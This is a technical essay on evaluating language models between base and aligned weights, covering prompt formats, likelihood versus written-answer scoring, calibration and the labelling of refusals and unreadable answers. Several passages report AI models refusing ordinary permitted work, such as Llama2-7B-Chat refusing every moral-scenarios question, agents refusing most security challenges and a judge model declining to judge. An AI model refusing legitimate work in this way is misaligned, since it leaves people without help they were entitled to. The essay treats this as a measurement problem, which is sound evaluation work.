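The alignment test by Schreiber and Goldstein gives base and aligned models the same unfinished sentences. It has 240 prompts, 30 on each of eight topics, including deception, power-seeking and obedience. One begins "When I discover corporate fraud, my responsibility is", and another "To gain more influence over humans, I would". Each model completes every prompt three times, so the judge model rates 720 completions for each model.

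One argument for sentence-completion prompts is that base models complete text by default and aligned models can complete sentences equally well. This makes the test much fairer to base models than a set of instructions would be. But the two models may interpret the same words differently. An aligned model is trained to respond as an AI assistant, so it may treat "I" as referring to itself. A base model may continue the sentence as a human narrator, a fictional villain or anyone else who could plausibly have written it. A difference in scores could therefore reflect different speakers as well as different values.

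The speaker matters less for a capability test, since the symbol for potassium is K in both a textbook and a novel. But completion prompts suit short facts much better than multi-step problems, and a researcher would have to rewrite most benchmarks to use them.

Minder and colleagues wrote four-option questions to test whether a model follows values the researchers had chosen. After further training on chemistry text, some models became much less likely to begin a reply with an answer letter and more likely to begin with ordinary prose. The researchers then changed the prompt so that the model had to complete the words "The best course of action is option". Several prompts of this kind raised one model's score from 40.1% to between 55.3% and 56.6%, with no change in its weights.

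Someone using only the original prompt would have greatly overestimated how much the chemistry training had damaged the model's values. In experiments on induced misalignment, fine-tuning on code could disrupt answer formats in a similar way, so a format that works before fine-tuning may need checking again afterwards.

A simpler way to match inputs is to send every model the same raw question with no template. *LLM DNA* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this when comparing models' responses to detect which models descend from one another. Leaving out the chat template for the aligned models raised detection accuracy by one to three percentage points. The paper suggests that this makes the comparison with base models fairer because both kinds of model receive text in the same style.

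The evidence for an improvement is weak. The dataset has 166 pairs of models, and a fifth of them form the test set, so one extra correct pair adds three points. The standard deviations across five runs are around five points. Even if the improvement is real, it is in how well the researchers could recognise related models, and it does not show that the models answered questions better.

### Does a chat template lower scores?

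Westerhoff and colleagues tested the 1+1 example prompt with and without each model's chat template and found that the template lowered accuracy on all six models, by 0.5 to 39 points. If aligned models really do better without their templates, there would be little reason to use templates anywhere on a path between base and aligned weights.

But the result depends on where the example goes. In this comparison, the whole prompt, including the solved example, was a single user message. In the chat test described earlier, the example was a separate turn, with the 2 in the assistant's reply. The table shows percent accuracy for the three arrangements.

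| Model | Plain text | Chat, example in its own turn | Chat, example inside the user's message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 19.3 | 13.2 | 7.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22.6 | 21.6 | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.0 | 35.0 | 36.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.7 | 30.0 | 33.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.8 | 51.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 19.2 | 18.8 | 2.5 |

The comparison is rough because the first two columns use 10,000 questions and the last uses 200, and the middle column uses a slightly different instruction and scoring program. But these differences can hardly explain why Qwen3-32B scores 51.4% in one chat format and 1.0% in another. The model gets its best result by a wide margin when the chat template is used with the example in its own turn, so the template isn't harmful in itself.

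Some of the other drops are too small to mean much. With 200 questions, Qwen3-8B's half-point loss is one question and Qwen2.5-3B's two-point loss is four. The 50-token limit probably also lowers scores more in chat formats, since aligned models tend to write longer replies in them. These results show that a template can lower an aligned model's score, but not that removing it always helps.

A plain-text format can also keep the structure of a conversation. Minder and colleagues replaced the chat template with five short factual exchanges between a user and an assistant, labelled in plain text, followed by the real question. They stopped the model when it began to write another user line. Capability scores for their aligned models changed by at most three points, although several of the capability tests had never used the template.

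The same change substantially reduced refusals. If that holds for larger models, plain-text prompts would correct for some refusals near the aligned end as well as unreadable answers near the base end. But the refusal rate measured with them would be a poor guide to how often the model refuses in a chat.

### A different format for each endpoint

Many researchers give base and aligned models different prompts. The table shows how Minder and colleagues did this for the tests they ran on both kinds of model.

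| Benchmark | Solved examples | Base model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | No template | Template |
| GSM8K | 3 | No template | Template |
| ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge | 10 | No template | No template |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 0 | No template | No template |

ARC and PIQA were run without chat templates because the system prompt and role labels can push a model into an assistant mode that hides some effects of fine-tuning and makes comparisons between models unfair. The aligned models were still given their chat template on GSM8K, where the model writes out its solution.

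This design is sensible for their question because they mostly compared models at the same stage of training, which had the same format. They warn readers not to conflate the two sets of settings, and for the same reason they treat scores on their test of values from before and after alignment training as not comparable.

An interpolation path involves the kind of comparison they warn against. If the base model's MMLU score comes from a bare prompt and the aligned model's from a chat template, the difference between the scores reflects both training and prompt format. The mixed models have no obvious format of their own, and switching formats at some α could produce a jump like those at the aligned endpoint in Hu and colleagues' sweep.

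### Choosing formats for a whole path

A researcher can use one format throughout, find the best format for each model, or run several formats at every α. The invented scores below illustrate how much this choice can affect the results for a single path.

| Format | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot chat | 15% | 48% | 60% |
| Five-shot plain text | 56% | 58% | 54% |
| Sentence completion | 50% | 53% | 47% |

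With a fixed chat format, the aligned model looks four times as capable as the base model. With fixed five-shot prompts, capability seems to fall slightly in the second half of the path. With each model's best format, the scores are 56%, 58% and 60%, which looks like slow, steady improvement.

With one fixed format, only the weights change between measurements, but the format may suit one end of the path better than the other. A chat template usually favours the aligned end. Plain text removes that advantage but may put the aligned end at a disadvantage. Qwen3-32B scored 16.6 points lower with a plain-text example than with the example in its own chat turn, so a plain-text path ending at that model could show a large loss of capability that isn't real. Where the handicap is closer to the three points Minder and colleagues observed, a fixed plain-text format seems reasonable for detecting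 large changes but unreliable for small ones.

Choosing the best format for each model avoids penalising a model for an unsuitable prompt. The best format will probably change along a path. Voronov and colleagues tested 21 models on four classification datasets and found that the best few-shot formats didn't carry over reliably from one model to another, even within a family. A poor format could reduce a strong model to random guessing. Neighbouring models on a path are more alike than most members of a family, so their best formats may agree more often, but those of the two endpoints could easily differ.

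The highest of several scores is partly due to luck. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 50% with each of ten formats. On a test of 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.5 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten scores would be about five points too high on average. In practice the formats share the same questions, so their errors are correlated and the inflation is smaller. The inflation also won't be the same for all weights, and may be larger near the base end, where scores may vary more between formats.

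To reduce this problem, the researcher should try the same list of formats at every α, because a longer search finds higher scores, and should choose the format using different questions from those used to report the score. In the study by Voronov and colleagues, the tenth-best of 30 formats reached about 90% of the best one's score on average. At that ratio, a model that scores 60% with its best format would score about 54% with its tenth-best. That gap could appear between two equally capable models on a path if the researcher searched carefully for a format at one point and used an arbitrary format at the next.

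Running every format at every α takes more compute, but it provides the data needed for both of the other policies. With three formats and 11 values of α, each benchmark takes 33 runs instead of 11. The researcher can plot one curve for each format and still calculate a best-format curve, using separate questions to choose the format and to score it. In the invented example, the full table shows that the huge rise appears only in chat format. The two plain formats both show a small fall after the midpoint, which would deserve a larger test.

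Separate curves for each format are more informative than their average, because the average depends on which formats go into it. In the invented table, the average score rises from about 40% at the base end to 54% at the aligned end, almost entirely because of the chat prompts. The rise would be smaller with more plain formats and larger with more chat formats. However, Voronov and colleagues found that combining a model's predictions across several layouts raised average accuracy and made the results less sensitive to layout.

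Even a full set of curves covers only the formats that the researcher tried. The mixed models may be the hardest to prompt well, because developers design chat templates for aligned models and benchmark authors have long used few-shot prompts for base models, but hardly anyone has designed prompts for mixed ones. A dip in the middle of every curve could therefore still be caused by the prompts rather than by a loss of capability.

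## Scoring answer probabilities instead of generated text

Likelihood scoring avoids many of these prompt problems because the model doesn't write a reply, and every model on the path gets a score on every question. But alignment training also changes the probabilities for reasons unrelated to what the model knows, and some scores are much more sensitive to this than others.

### Three ways to compute a score

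In letter scoring, the prompt x contains the question, the lettered options and the word "Answer:". The program compares the probabilities of the letters as the next token:

chosen letter = whichever of A, B, C and D has the largest P(letter | x)

In full-text scoring, x usually contains only the question and "Answer:". The program appends each option in turn and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens. Every extra token lowers the total, which puts long options at a disadvantage, so researchers often divide by length. For an option with tokens t₁ to t_k and n characters, the score is

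s = [log P(t₁ | x) + log P(t₂ | x, t₁) + … + log P(t_k | x, t₁, …, t_k₋₁)] / n

and the option with the highest score is the model's choice. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, a proposed standard for evaluating language models, also describe dividing by the number of tokens, and subtracting the log-probability that the option has without the question. The subtraction removes the advantage of phrases that are common anyway. It worked best for all 15 of their base models on one science benchmark, while dividing by characters worked best for all 15 on a test of everyday situations. A researcher should therefore choose the method for each benchmark in advance and keep it the same at every α.

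Bits per byte ignores the wrong options and measures the model's loss on the correct one:

bits per byte = −[log₂ P(t₁ | x) + … + log₂ P(t_k | x, t₁, …, t_k₋₁)] / (number of bytes in the correct answer)

Lower values are better. For plain English text, where each character takes one byte, the measure equals the correct option's score s with the sign reversed and the logarithm in base 2. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) use a closely related measure, the probability of the correct answer. They point out that accuracy doesn't improve until the correct option overtakes all the others, whereas a continuous measure can show gradual progress before that.

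### One question, two answers

Gu and colleagues illustrate the formats with a school science question about what Earth's core is mostly made of. The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz, and the answer is iron. The probabilities below are invented, but a model with weights close to the base model's could plausibly produce them.

| Option | Probability of the letter | Probability of the full text | Log-probability per character |
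|---|---|---|---|
| A. basalt | 34% | 2% | −0.65 |
| B. iron | 31% | 20% | −0.40 |
| C. magma | 20% | 5% | −0.60 |
| D. quartz | 5% | 1% | −0.77 |

Letter scoring chooses A, which is wrong, while full-text scoring chooses the correct answer, iron. The model associates Earth's core with iron, but it doesn't reliably connect iron with the letter B, and it may be biased toward A in general. Its loss on "iron" is log₂(1/0.20) = 2.32 bits over four bytes, or 0.58 bits per byte.

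Full-text scoring can go wrong too. If the model gave iron a probability of 6%, iron would still be the most probable option, but its score per character would fall to −0.70 and magma would score higher. Dividing by length overcorrects because "iron" is short. Full-text scoring also doesn't work for an option such as "none of the above", which makes no sense if the prompt doesn't show the other options.

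### Why they suit a path

These scores leave out r and u, which distort generative scores at the two ends of a path. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which introduces a set of university-level mathematics questions, adds that the scores don't depend on temperature and stay the same across repeated runs.

Leaving out refusals can make a large difference. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, found that Llama2-7B-Chat refused all 895 questions in MMLU's "moral scenarios" subject when it wrote its answers. These refusals alone account for about 6% of the benchmark. Letter scoring gives the model an ordinary score on those questions, which helps in measuring knowledge but would mislead anyone who wanted to know how the model behaves.

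*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* also claims that likelihood ranking reduces the influence of the order of the options. This is true when the model never sees the other options, because then there is no order, but it is doubtful for letter scoring. In *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) shuffled the options for four aligned models. The top-ranked letter was less stable than the written answer for three of them, and equally stable for the fourth, Mistral-7B.

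### Linking letters to options

Letter scoring requires the model to work out which option is right and which letter stands for it. Base models differ a lot in how well they do this. Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores, including two sets that both used 25 solved examples. Llama2-13B and Llama3-8B scored about the same with full-text scoring (59.4% and 60.2%), but 67.6% and 78.6% with letter scoring. If two neighbouring models on a path differed in this way, the letter curve would rise steeply while the full-text curve stayed flat.

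The extra gain might come from better use of letters, or from seeing the alternatives before choosing. Qian and colleagues tested a hybrid format that could help separate these explanations. It lists the options without letters and then scores their full text. If the hybrid curve is flat and the letter curve rises, the link between letters and options is the likely cause.

Qian and colleagues compared evaluation methods on 26 base models with 2 billion parameters and three larger ones. They judged each method by whether its scores rose during training, were clearly above chance and ranked models consistently. Scoring the full text of each answer, without showing the options in the prompt, worked better for the small models, while scoring answer letters became more competitive for the large ones. The best method may therefore also change along a path from base to aligned weights, but they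 didn't test aligned models.

In *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) compared base and aligned models, testing 95 in total on ten multiple-choice datasets. They used another language model to turn every option into a statement, such as "Earth's core is primarily composed of iron", then checked whether each tested model assigned the true statement the highest average log-probability per token. They also asked each model to write its answer.

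Accuracy on the statements followed nearly the same curve for base and aligned models. Accuracy on written answers rose much faster with size, and it passed statement accuracy at smaller sizes in aligned models than in base models. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning mainly improves how a model turns its preferences into answers and leaves the preferences largely unchanged. If they are right, statement accuracy should stay almost flat along an interpolation path.

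But statement scores also rose only slowly with model size and levelled off well below the best written scores. Large models surely know much more than small ones, so a test that barely separates them could easily miss a moderate change along a path, and a flat curve from it is weak evidence that capability is constant. The comparison of written answers also has a problem, because base and aligned models got different prompts, with a chat template where one was available.

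In a smaller check on 51 models, Bondielli and colleagues also scored the options in their original multiple-choice context. These scores tracked the scores from generated answers rather than the statement scores. Likelihood scoring with the options in the prompt may therefore have a similar bias toward aligned models as generative scoring, even though it doesn't require parsing a response.

### When the top-ranked letter isn't the written answer

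The next table compares the letter an aligned model ranks first with the answer it writes, on MMLU questions without solved examples. The Gemma figures come from *Look at the Text* and the rest from *My Answer is C*. In both studies, the prompt asked for a single letter, and a trained classifier labeled the written answers.

| Model | Top-ranked letter differs from written answer | Accuracy, top-ranked letter | Accuracy, written answer |
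|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama2-70B-Chat | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Llama2-13B-Chat | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama2-7B-Chat | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma-7B-Instruct | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

Letter scoring underestimates the models with the most mismatches, by about 20 points for Gemma. The two scoring methods can also disagree on individual questions when their overall accuracies are nearly equal. Mixtral's two scores differ by only 0.4 points, but the methods give different answers on one question in eleven.

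Mismatches happen because an aligned model often doesn't begin its reply with the letter. It may start with "Sure", and Gemma usually starts by repeating "Answer:". The program then compares the letters' probabilities at a position where the model wasn't going to output one. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes another failure, in which a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C" counts as A.

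On survey questions about public issues, Wang, Ma and colleagues found that the answer letter a model ranked first differed from its written answer in up to 66.2% of cases. Llama2-7B-Chat refused just over half of these questions under one instruction, but many of the mismatches did not involve refusals. The letter probabilities were also sensitive to the prompt. When it included a dummy example with the answer "C", Llama2-70B-Chat ranked C first about 85% of the time, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

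These models date from 2023 and early 2024, but newer ones have the same problem. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a book on measuring and running language models, scored Qwen3-14B on 1,000 MMLU questions in four ways:

| Method | Chat template | Solved examples | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | yes | 0 | 77.2% |
| Written answer | yes | 5 | 75.2% |
| Likelihood of the options | no | 5 | 75.8% |
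| Letter probabilities at the first position | yes | 0 or 5, not stated | 21.1% |

The last score is slightly below the 25% expected from guessing, so the letter probabilities at that position evidently aren't a useful measure of the model's knowledge. The gap between first-position scoring with a template and written answers was 56 points for Qwen3-14B, 12.6 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.6 for Mistral-7B. Verma didn't isolate the cause, but Qwen3 models often open a reply with a marker that introduces their reasoning, which would push the letter out of the first position.

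The error can favour either log-probabilities or written answers. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, Gemma-4 scored 86.6% on one test with log-probabilities and 45.7% with written answers, while Qwen3.6 scored 59.2% with log-probabilities and 85.9% with written answers. Each method puts a different model well ahead, and no fixed correction could convert one kind of score into the other.

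Output prefilling can remedy the problem with letter scoring by starting the model's reply with words such as "The correct option is" so that a letter naturally comes next. Minder and colleagues' reworded prompts, described earlier, worked in much the same way. Another option is to omit the chat template, which gave Qwen3-14B a score close to those from its written answers. On a path, the researcher should add up the probabilities of the four letters at each α. If the total is close to 1 at one end and close to 0 at the other, the letter scores aren't comparable, even though the program reports one for every question.

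### Sharper probabilities after alignment

Alignment often makes a model much more confident without making it more accurate. Hu and colleagues measured this in their sweep with expected calibration error, which groups a model's answers by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The error is zero if accuracy matches confidence at every level, so that, for example, the model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence.

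The table shows the error on MMLU-Pro for mixes made with SLERP, along with the change in accuracy between the endpoints.

| Model | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.53 | −2.5 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.45 | −0.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.19 | +5.0 points |

The aligned Gemma model answers 39.8% of questions correctly. If it is overconfident at every confidence level, its calibration error of 0.53 means that its average confidence is about 93%. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding on GPQA, where average confidence rose from around 40% in base models to over 90% in aligned ones.

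The change of prompt at the aligned endpoint, which may explain the jumps in the accuracy curves, could also explain part of the final increase in error. It can't explain most of Gemma's increase, since the error had already reached 0.43 at α = 0.9. It could explain nearly all of Llama's, because the error hardly changed before the endpoint. Sharpening may therefore be gradual across Gemma's mixed models and almost absent from Llama's.

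*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports similar sharpening in a newer model. On GSM8K, the base version of Gemma4-31B spreads its probability over many possible first tokens, while the aligned version puts nearly all of it on one. Yet the aligned model solved about as many problems when forced to start with a less likely token, so the low probability of those tokens didn't mean they led to worse answers.

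### Why accuracy is less exposed than loss

Accuracy depends only on which option the model ranks first, while loss depends on how much probability the correct option gets. Suppose a model gives its four ranked options 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% on every question, and the option at each rank is correct on that share of questions. The model is then perfectly calibrated. Raising every probability to the tenth power and rescaling the results to add up to one makes its distribution sharper.

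| Model's ranking of the correct option | Share of questions | Original probability | Loss in bits | Sharpened probability | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% | 1.32 | 94.6% | 0.08 |
| Second | 30% | 30% | 1.74 | 5.3% | 4.23 |
| Third | 20% | 20% | 2.32 | 0.09% | 10.08 |
| Fourth | 10% | 10% | 3.32 | 0.00009% | 20.08 |

Sharpening doesn't change how the model ranks the options on any question, so accuracy stays at 40%. But the average loss rises from 1.85 to 5.33 bits, and the calibration error rises from zero to 0.55, close to that of the aligned Gemma model. Someone who looked only at the loss would wrongly conclude that the model had lost a great deal of knowledge.

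The correct option ranks last on a tenth of the questions, and those questions contribute more than a third of the new loss. *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) describes the same weakness in scores that compare two responses. Counting which response ranks higher gives a bounded and fairly stable score, while averaging the size of the gap gives one that is sensitive to length, rare tokens and extremely improbable texts.

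Bits per byte has a further problem because it scores only one answer. If an aligned model tends to answer in full sentences, such as "Earth's core is made mostly of iron", it may give the bare word "iron" a low probability. When the program compares options, this affects all four in roughly the same way and largely cancels out. With bits per byte it doesn't cancel, so the change in style raises the loss.

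A researcher who wants a continuous measure could undo some of the sharpening with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-probabilities by a constant and then rescales the probabilities. The researcher chooses the constant using separate questions with known answers. Choosing it separately at each α would make the losses more comparable. In the table, temperature scaling would restore the original probabilities exactly. Hu and colleagues note that the method needs labelled examples for every task and can't improve accuracy, but neither is a serious objection when the aim is only to measure.

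Accuracy can also change, because real alignment training doesn't sharpen every probability by the same factor and can reorder two options that are close. Bondielli and colleagues found that most models gave their top two statements almost equal probability, so small changes could flip many of those choices. Even uniform sharpening can reorder full-text scores, because the model rescales its probabilities separately at each token of an option. Still, Gemma's accuracy fell by only 2.5 points while its calibration error rose more than twentyfold, so top-choice accuracy is a much safer measure than calibration along a path between base and aligned weights.

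### Abilities that fixed options don't test

Likelihood scoring can miss a real change in capability because the model only ranks answers that someone else has written. In Verma's tests on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 93.3% with responses averaging about 290 tokens. Scoring the probability of the final number straight after the question would remove that working and test whether the model can guess the result immediately, which is a different and much weaker ability.

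The same limit applies to code and tool use. Many different programs can solve a task, so a low probability for one reference solution doesn't show that the model would write a program that fails. To use a tool well, a model must react to results that don't exist until it calls the tool. A question with four fixed options can test whether a model recognises a good next step, but not whether it can carry out twenty steps and recover from a mistake.

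A likelihood curve can therefore stay flat even when performance on other tasks changes a lot. Between Gemma-3-12B's base and aligned weights, accuracy barely moves on MMLU-Pro but more than triples on the hardest MATH problems, and at least part of that rise probably reflects a real gain in capability. Letting the model write out its reasoning before comparing the probabilities of the final answers would test more of what it can do, but the model could again refuse, drift off the question or run out of tokens before answering.

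## Counting refusals and unreadable answers separately from wrong ones

When a test requires the model to write its answer, the scoring program can record why the model lost each point. Labelling the responses takes some care, and even perfect labels can't show how the model would have done on the questions it didn't answer.

### Four outcomes

Each response gets one of four labels. The examples below are replies to "What is the chemical symbol for potassium?", for which the correct answer is K.

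| Outcome | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Gives a final answer that matches the key | "Potassium's symbol is K." |
| Wrong | Gives a final answer that doesn't match the key | "The symbol is P." |
| Unreadable | Doesn't decline, but gives no identifiable final answer | "What is the chemical symbol for calcium?" |
| Refused | Declines and gives no answer | "I can't help with questions about reactive metals." |

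The share of correct responses is still the ordinary benchmark score. The other three shares give the refusal rate r, the unreadable share u and the accuracy a from the original split of the score.

The program should check for an answer before it checks for a refusal, because a response can open like a refusal and still answer the question, as in "I'm sorry, I can't give chemistry advice, but the symbol is K." "I don't know" counts as a refusal under the definition used here, but it should be noted separately because, unlike a safety refusal, it is some evidence of ignorance.

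Technical failures don't belong in any of the four groups, and the researcher should rerun them. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* describes a test that limited GPT-5.4 to five tokens per reply when the provider's minimum was 16. All 2,189 requests failed, and the model scored 0.3% only because letters in the error messages happened to match some of the correct answers. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

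### Finding answers in the wrong format

The simplest extractor is a regular expression, or regex, a rule that searches text for a fixed pattern. It takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but it misses answers in any form its author didn't expect. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) measured this problem on GSM8K by comparing a regex with Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model that read each response and extracted the answer. The regex looked for "The final answer is" followed directly by a number, so even a dollar sign before the number would make it miss the answer.

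Mistral-7B scored 10.4% when the regex extracted its answers and 52.4% when the language model did. GPT-3.5-Turbo rose from 43.7% to 75.5% and Llama-3-8B from 46.9% to 55.7%, which reversed their order. Gemma-2-9B, which mostly used the expected words, gained only 3.5 points. Tam and colleagues also had people read 300 responses from three tasks, and GPT-4-Turbo extracted the same answer as the human readers in 97.7% of cases. This is good evidence that language models can extract answers accurately, but only indirect evidence about Haiku, which did the extraction in the comparison with the regex.

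A loose string rule can do more harm than a strict one. One cybersecurity test in the *Benchmark Scores* audit takes the first option letter anywhere in a response. Primus-Merged, a small security model, wrote explanations instead of letters and scored 48 points below comparable models. The scoring program could read an explanation that begins "A firewall blocks…" as choosing option A and label it wrong instead of unreadable.

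*Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers* (Strozzi, 2026) reports the most extreme recent case. Strozzi fine-tuned small Qwen3.5 models on worked examples of reasoning procedures and tested them on 200 tasks. A program marked 167 of the tasks by looking for a line beginning "ANSWER:", and a judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, marked the other 33. The base 4B model scored 0 out of 200 under this mixed scoring. In spot checks, Strozzi found responses that reached the right answer through correct reasoning but didn't end with the required line. When the judge marked all 200 tasks, the same 4B model scored 85.0%.

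The table gives percent scores for prompts that didn't include a written procedure.

| Model | Mixed scoring | Judge for every task |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 0.8B, base | 62.5 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3.5 2B, base | 68.5 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, base | 0.0 | 85.0 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, fine-tuned | 83.5 | 92.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.5 | 95.5 |

Fine-tuning appears to take the 4B model from nothing to 83.5% under mixed scoring, but it adds only seven points when the judge scores the answers. On an interpolation path between the original and fine-tuned models, mixed scoring would therefore show a large rise in capability, most of which isn't real.

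But the missing answer line can't fully explain the score of zero. The judge marked the 33 free-form tasks under both methods, and a model that passes about 85% of tasks should have passed roughly 28 of them, for a total score of 14%. The two smaller base models also handled the same format. The 85.0% came from a fresh run rather than from rescoring the old responses, so something else may have gone wrong in the first run. Strozzi had a similar problem with the 0.8B base model, whose score rose from 51.0% to 62.5% when he ran it through the same software as the others.

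Comparisons that keep the responses fixed give a better estimate of how much tolerant extraction raises scores. The judge added 17 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, which had never trained on the answer line. It added 8.5 for the fine-tuned 4B model and 4.0 for the 0.8B base model. These gains are large enough to distort a path, but far smaller than 85 points.

The judge also adds some uncertainty. Strozzi had GPT-5.4 mark the same responses again, and the two judges agreed on all 400 verdicts for the fine-tuned 2B model. For the base 4B model they agreed on 93.25%, the lowest agreement in the study. With a written procedure in the prompt, Opus scored that model at 84.0% and GPT-5.4 scored it at 80.5%. Base models probably ramble more and state their conclusions less clearly, so tolerant scoring may be least certain for the models that need it most.

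It helps to show the language model only the question and the response, have it copy out the final answer, and let a program compare that answer with the key. A judge that sees the key may pick the right answer out of a response that mentions several. The instructions should also say to stop reading where the model being tested begins a new question, since base models often do that. The researcher should save every response so that a better extractor can later rescore the whole path without running the models again.

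### Recognising refusals

When the extractor finds no answer, the evaluator has to decide whether the response is a refusal or unreadable. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three automatic methods: searching for phrases, using a classifier trained to detect refusals, and asking a general language model.

According to *CompOrca* (2026), most work detects refusals by searching for the same thirteen opening phrases, which come from a 2023 paper on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training). Later studies found the list unreliable even for jailbreaks. The longer list in *Think Before Refusal* (2025) includes "I do not" and "I don't", which would also match "I don't need to convert the units" in a mathematics solution. The paper therefore had people confirm each match.

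One reason not to rely on a judge model is that it might refuse to judge. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge model declined a quarter of the items in a test of relevance judgements, while another declined none of them. If the software counts a refusal as a parsing failure, the report will show a formatting problem that doesn't exist.

Trained classifiers do somewhat better than phrase lists at identifying refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared both with three human annotators on responses to XSTest. WildGuard, a safety classifier, matched the human consensus on 96.3% of responses, compared with 90.0% for phrase matching. The comparison excludes responses on which the annotators disagreed, including some cases of partial compliance, which WildGuard labelled as refusals.

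General judge models make mistakes in both directions. In the survey described earlier, Zahraei and colleagues identified refusals by phrase matching, followed by a small Gemma model as the judge. Three people then read 500 responses that the judge had labeled as refusals and found a substantive answer in 27.2% of them. A rule-based check that agreed well with these readers flagged 36.5% of all 218,901 supposed refusals in the dataset as doubtful. Their refusal rates may therefore be much too high wherever they did not correct the judge's labels.

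*From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports the opposite problem, a judge that often failed to recognise indirect refusals on questions about bias and toxicity. The researchers had to write a different prompt for those topics.

Some disagreements come from how refusal is defined, and no detector can settle them. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) asked models to complete sentences and counted any response without a usable completion as a refusal, including replies that asked for the full prompt. That definition suits a study of whether users get help, but it would be badly misleading on an interpolation path. A base model's off-topic replies would count as refusals, so the refusal rate would appear to fall as alignment increased.

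A human check should therefore cover every label and every α. Checking only the responses marked as refusals can reveal false alarms but not missed refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (2026), a study of bias tests, acknowledges this limit in its own phrase rule. The researchers searched the unmarked responses for other refusal wordings and found none, but they didn't read a random sample of those responses. Such a sample has to be fairly large, because if 2% of the unmarked responses are refusals, there is a 13% chance that a random sample of 100 will include none.

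Repeating the automatic judgement is an easy way to find the difficult cases. *CompOrca* runs its judge five times on each response and publishes the vote counts. A researcher could accept the unanimous labels after a spot check and spend most of the human reading time on the split ones. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a judge model matched the final human labels on 95 of 100 responses, but five errors per 100 is still too many for an exam with few refusals.

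### Two ways to report refused runs

Researchers who have labelled the refusals still disagree about what to do with them. Two studies from 2026 made opposite choices.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested how AI agents handle 107 biology tasks, of which 61 are legitimate analyses based on published research and 46 conceal a hazard. In one version of the test, the agent decides whether someone should accept or refuse the task, instead of performing it. The pass rate is the share of valid decisions that are correct, so it excludes runs that the provider's safety filter blocked or that ended in an error, but the refusal rates include all attempts.

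Here a decision to refuse is an answer to the question, and it is the right answer for the hazardous tasks. Only the blocked runs count as refusals in the four-outcome scheme. Including them in the denominator can change measured accuracy substantially. In one setup with GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the legitimate tasks, and the model wrongly decided to refuse another 20%. Its accuracy on the legitimate tasks was therefore at most 40% with blocked runs included and at most 67% with them excluded.

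In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) scored refused runs as failures and reported the number of refusals beside the score. They ran each model three times on 39 Cybench security challenges, for 117 runs per model. A run counted as refused if it failed and its last message contained an apology, a statement of inability or a reference to policy, or if the provider's filter intervened.

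Claude Fable 5 scored 0% and refused all 117 runs before using any tools. Kassianik and colleagues attribute this to filtering rather than a lack of ability. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 runs and scored 9.4%, which is 11 of 117, so it solved every run it didn't refuse. Excluding refusals would raise its score to 100%.

Both numbers are accurate. The 9.4% estimates how often someone with that account would get a solution from the model, while the 100% covers only the few runs that got through. A capability curve needs an estimate of how many challenges Sol could solve if it tried them all, and neither number provides that.

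The refusal count may also include some runs where the model tried and failed. A model might write "I was unable to find the flag" after a long attempt. GPT-5.5 solved 110 runs and was counted as refusing the other seven, which would mean it never tried and failed. That is possible for a strong model, but a few of those seven may have been ordinary failures. If so, the success rate with refusals excluded is too high.

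Publishing all four counts avoids the dispute, since readers can then calculate either rate. For agents that take many steps, the final result should decide the label. Kassianik and colleagues also ran a defensive test in which a model could refuse at one step and still earn points later, so they reported refusals on that test without changing the score.

### Why accuracy on answered questions can mislead

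Leaving out the missing answers seems fair because it doesn't punish a model for refusing or for poor formatting. But it assumes that the missing questions were about as easy for the model as the others. Let m be the share of questions with no readable answer, whether refused or unreadable. Let b be the accuracy the model would have had on those questions. Its accuracy on the whole test would then be

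A = (1−m)·a + m·b

and the error from using a in place of A is

a − A = m·(a − b)

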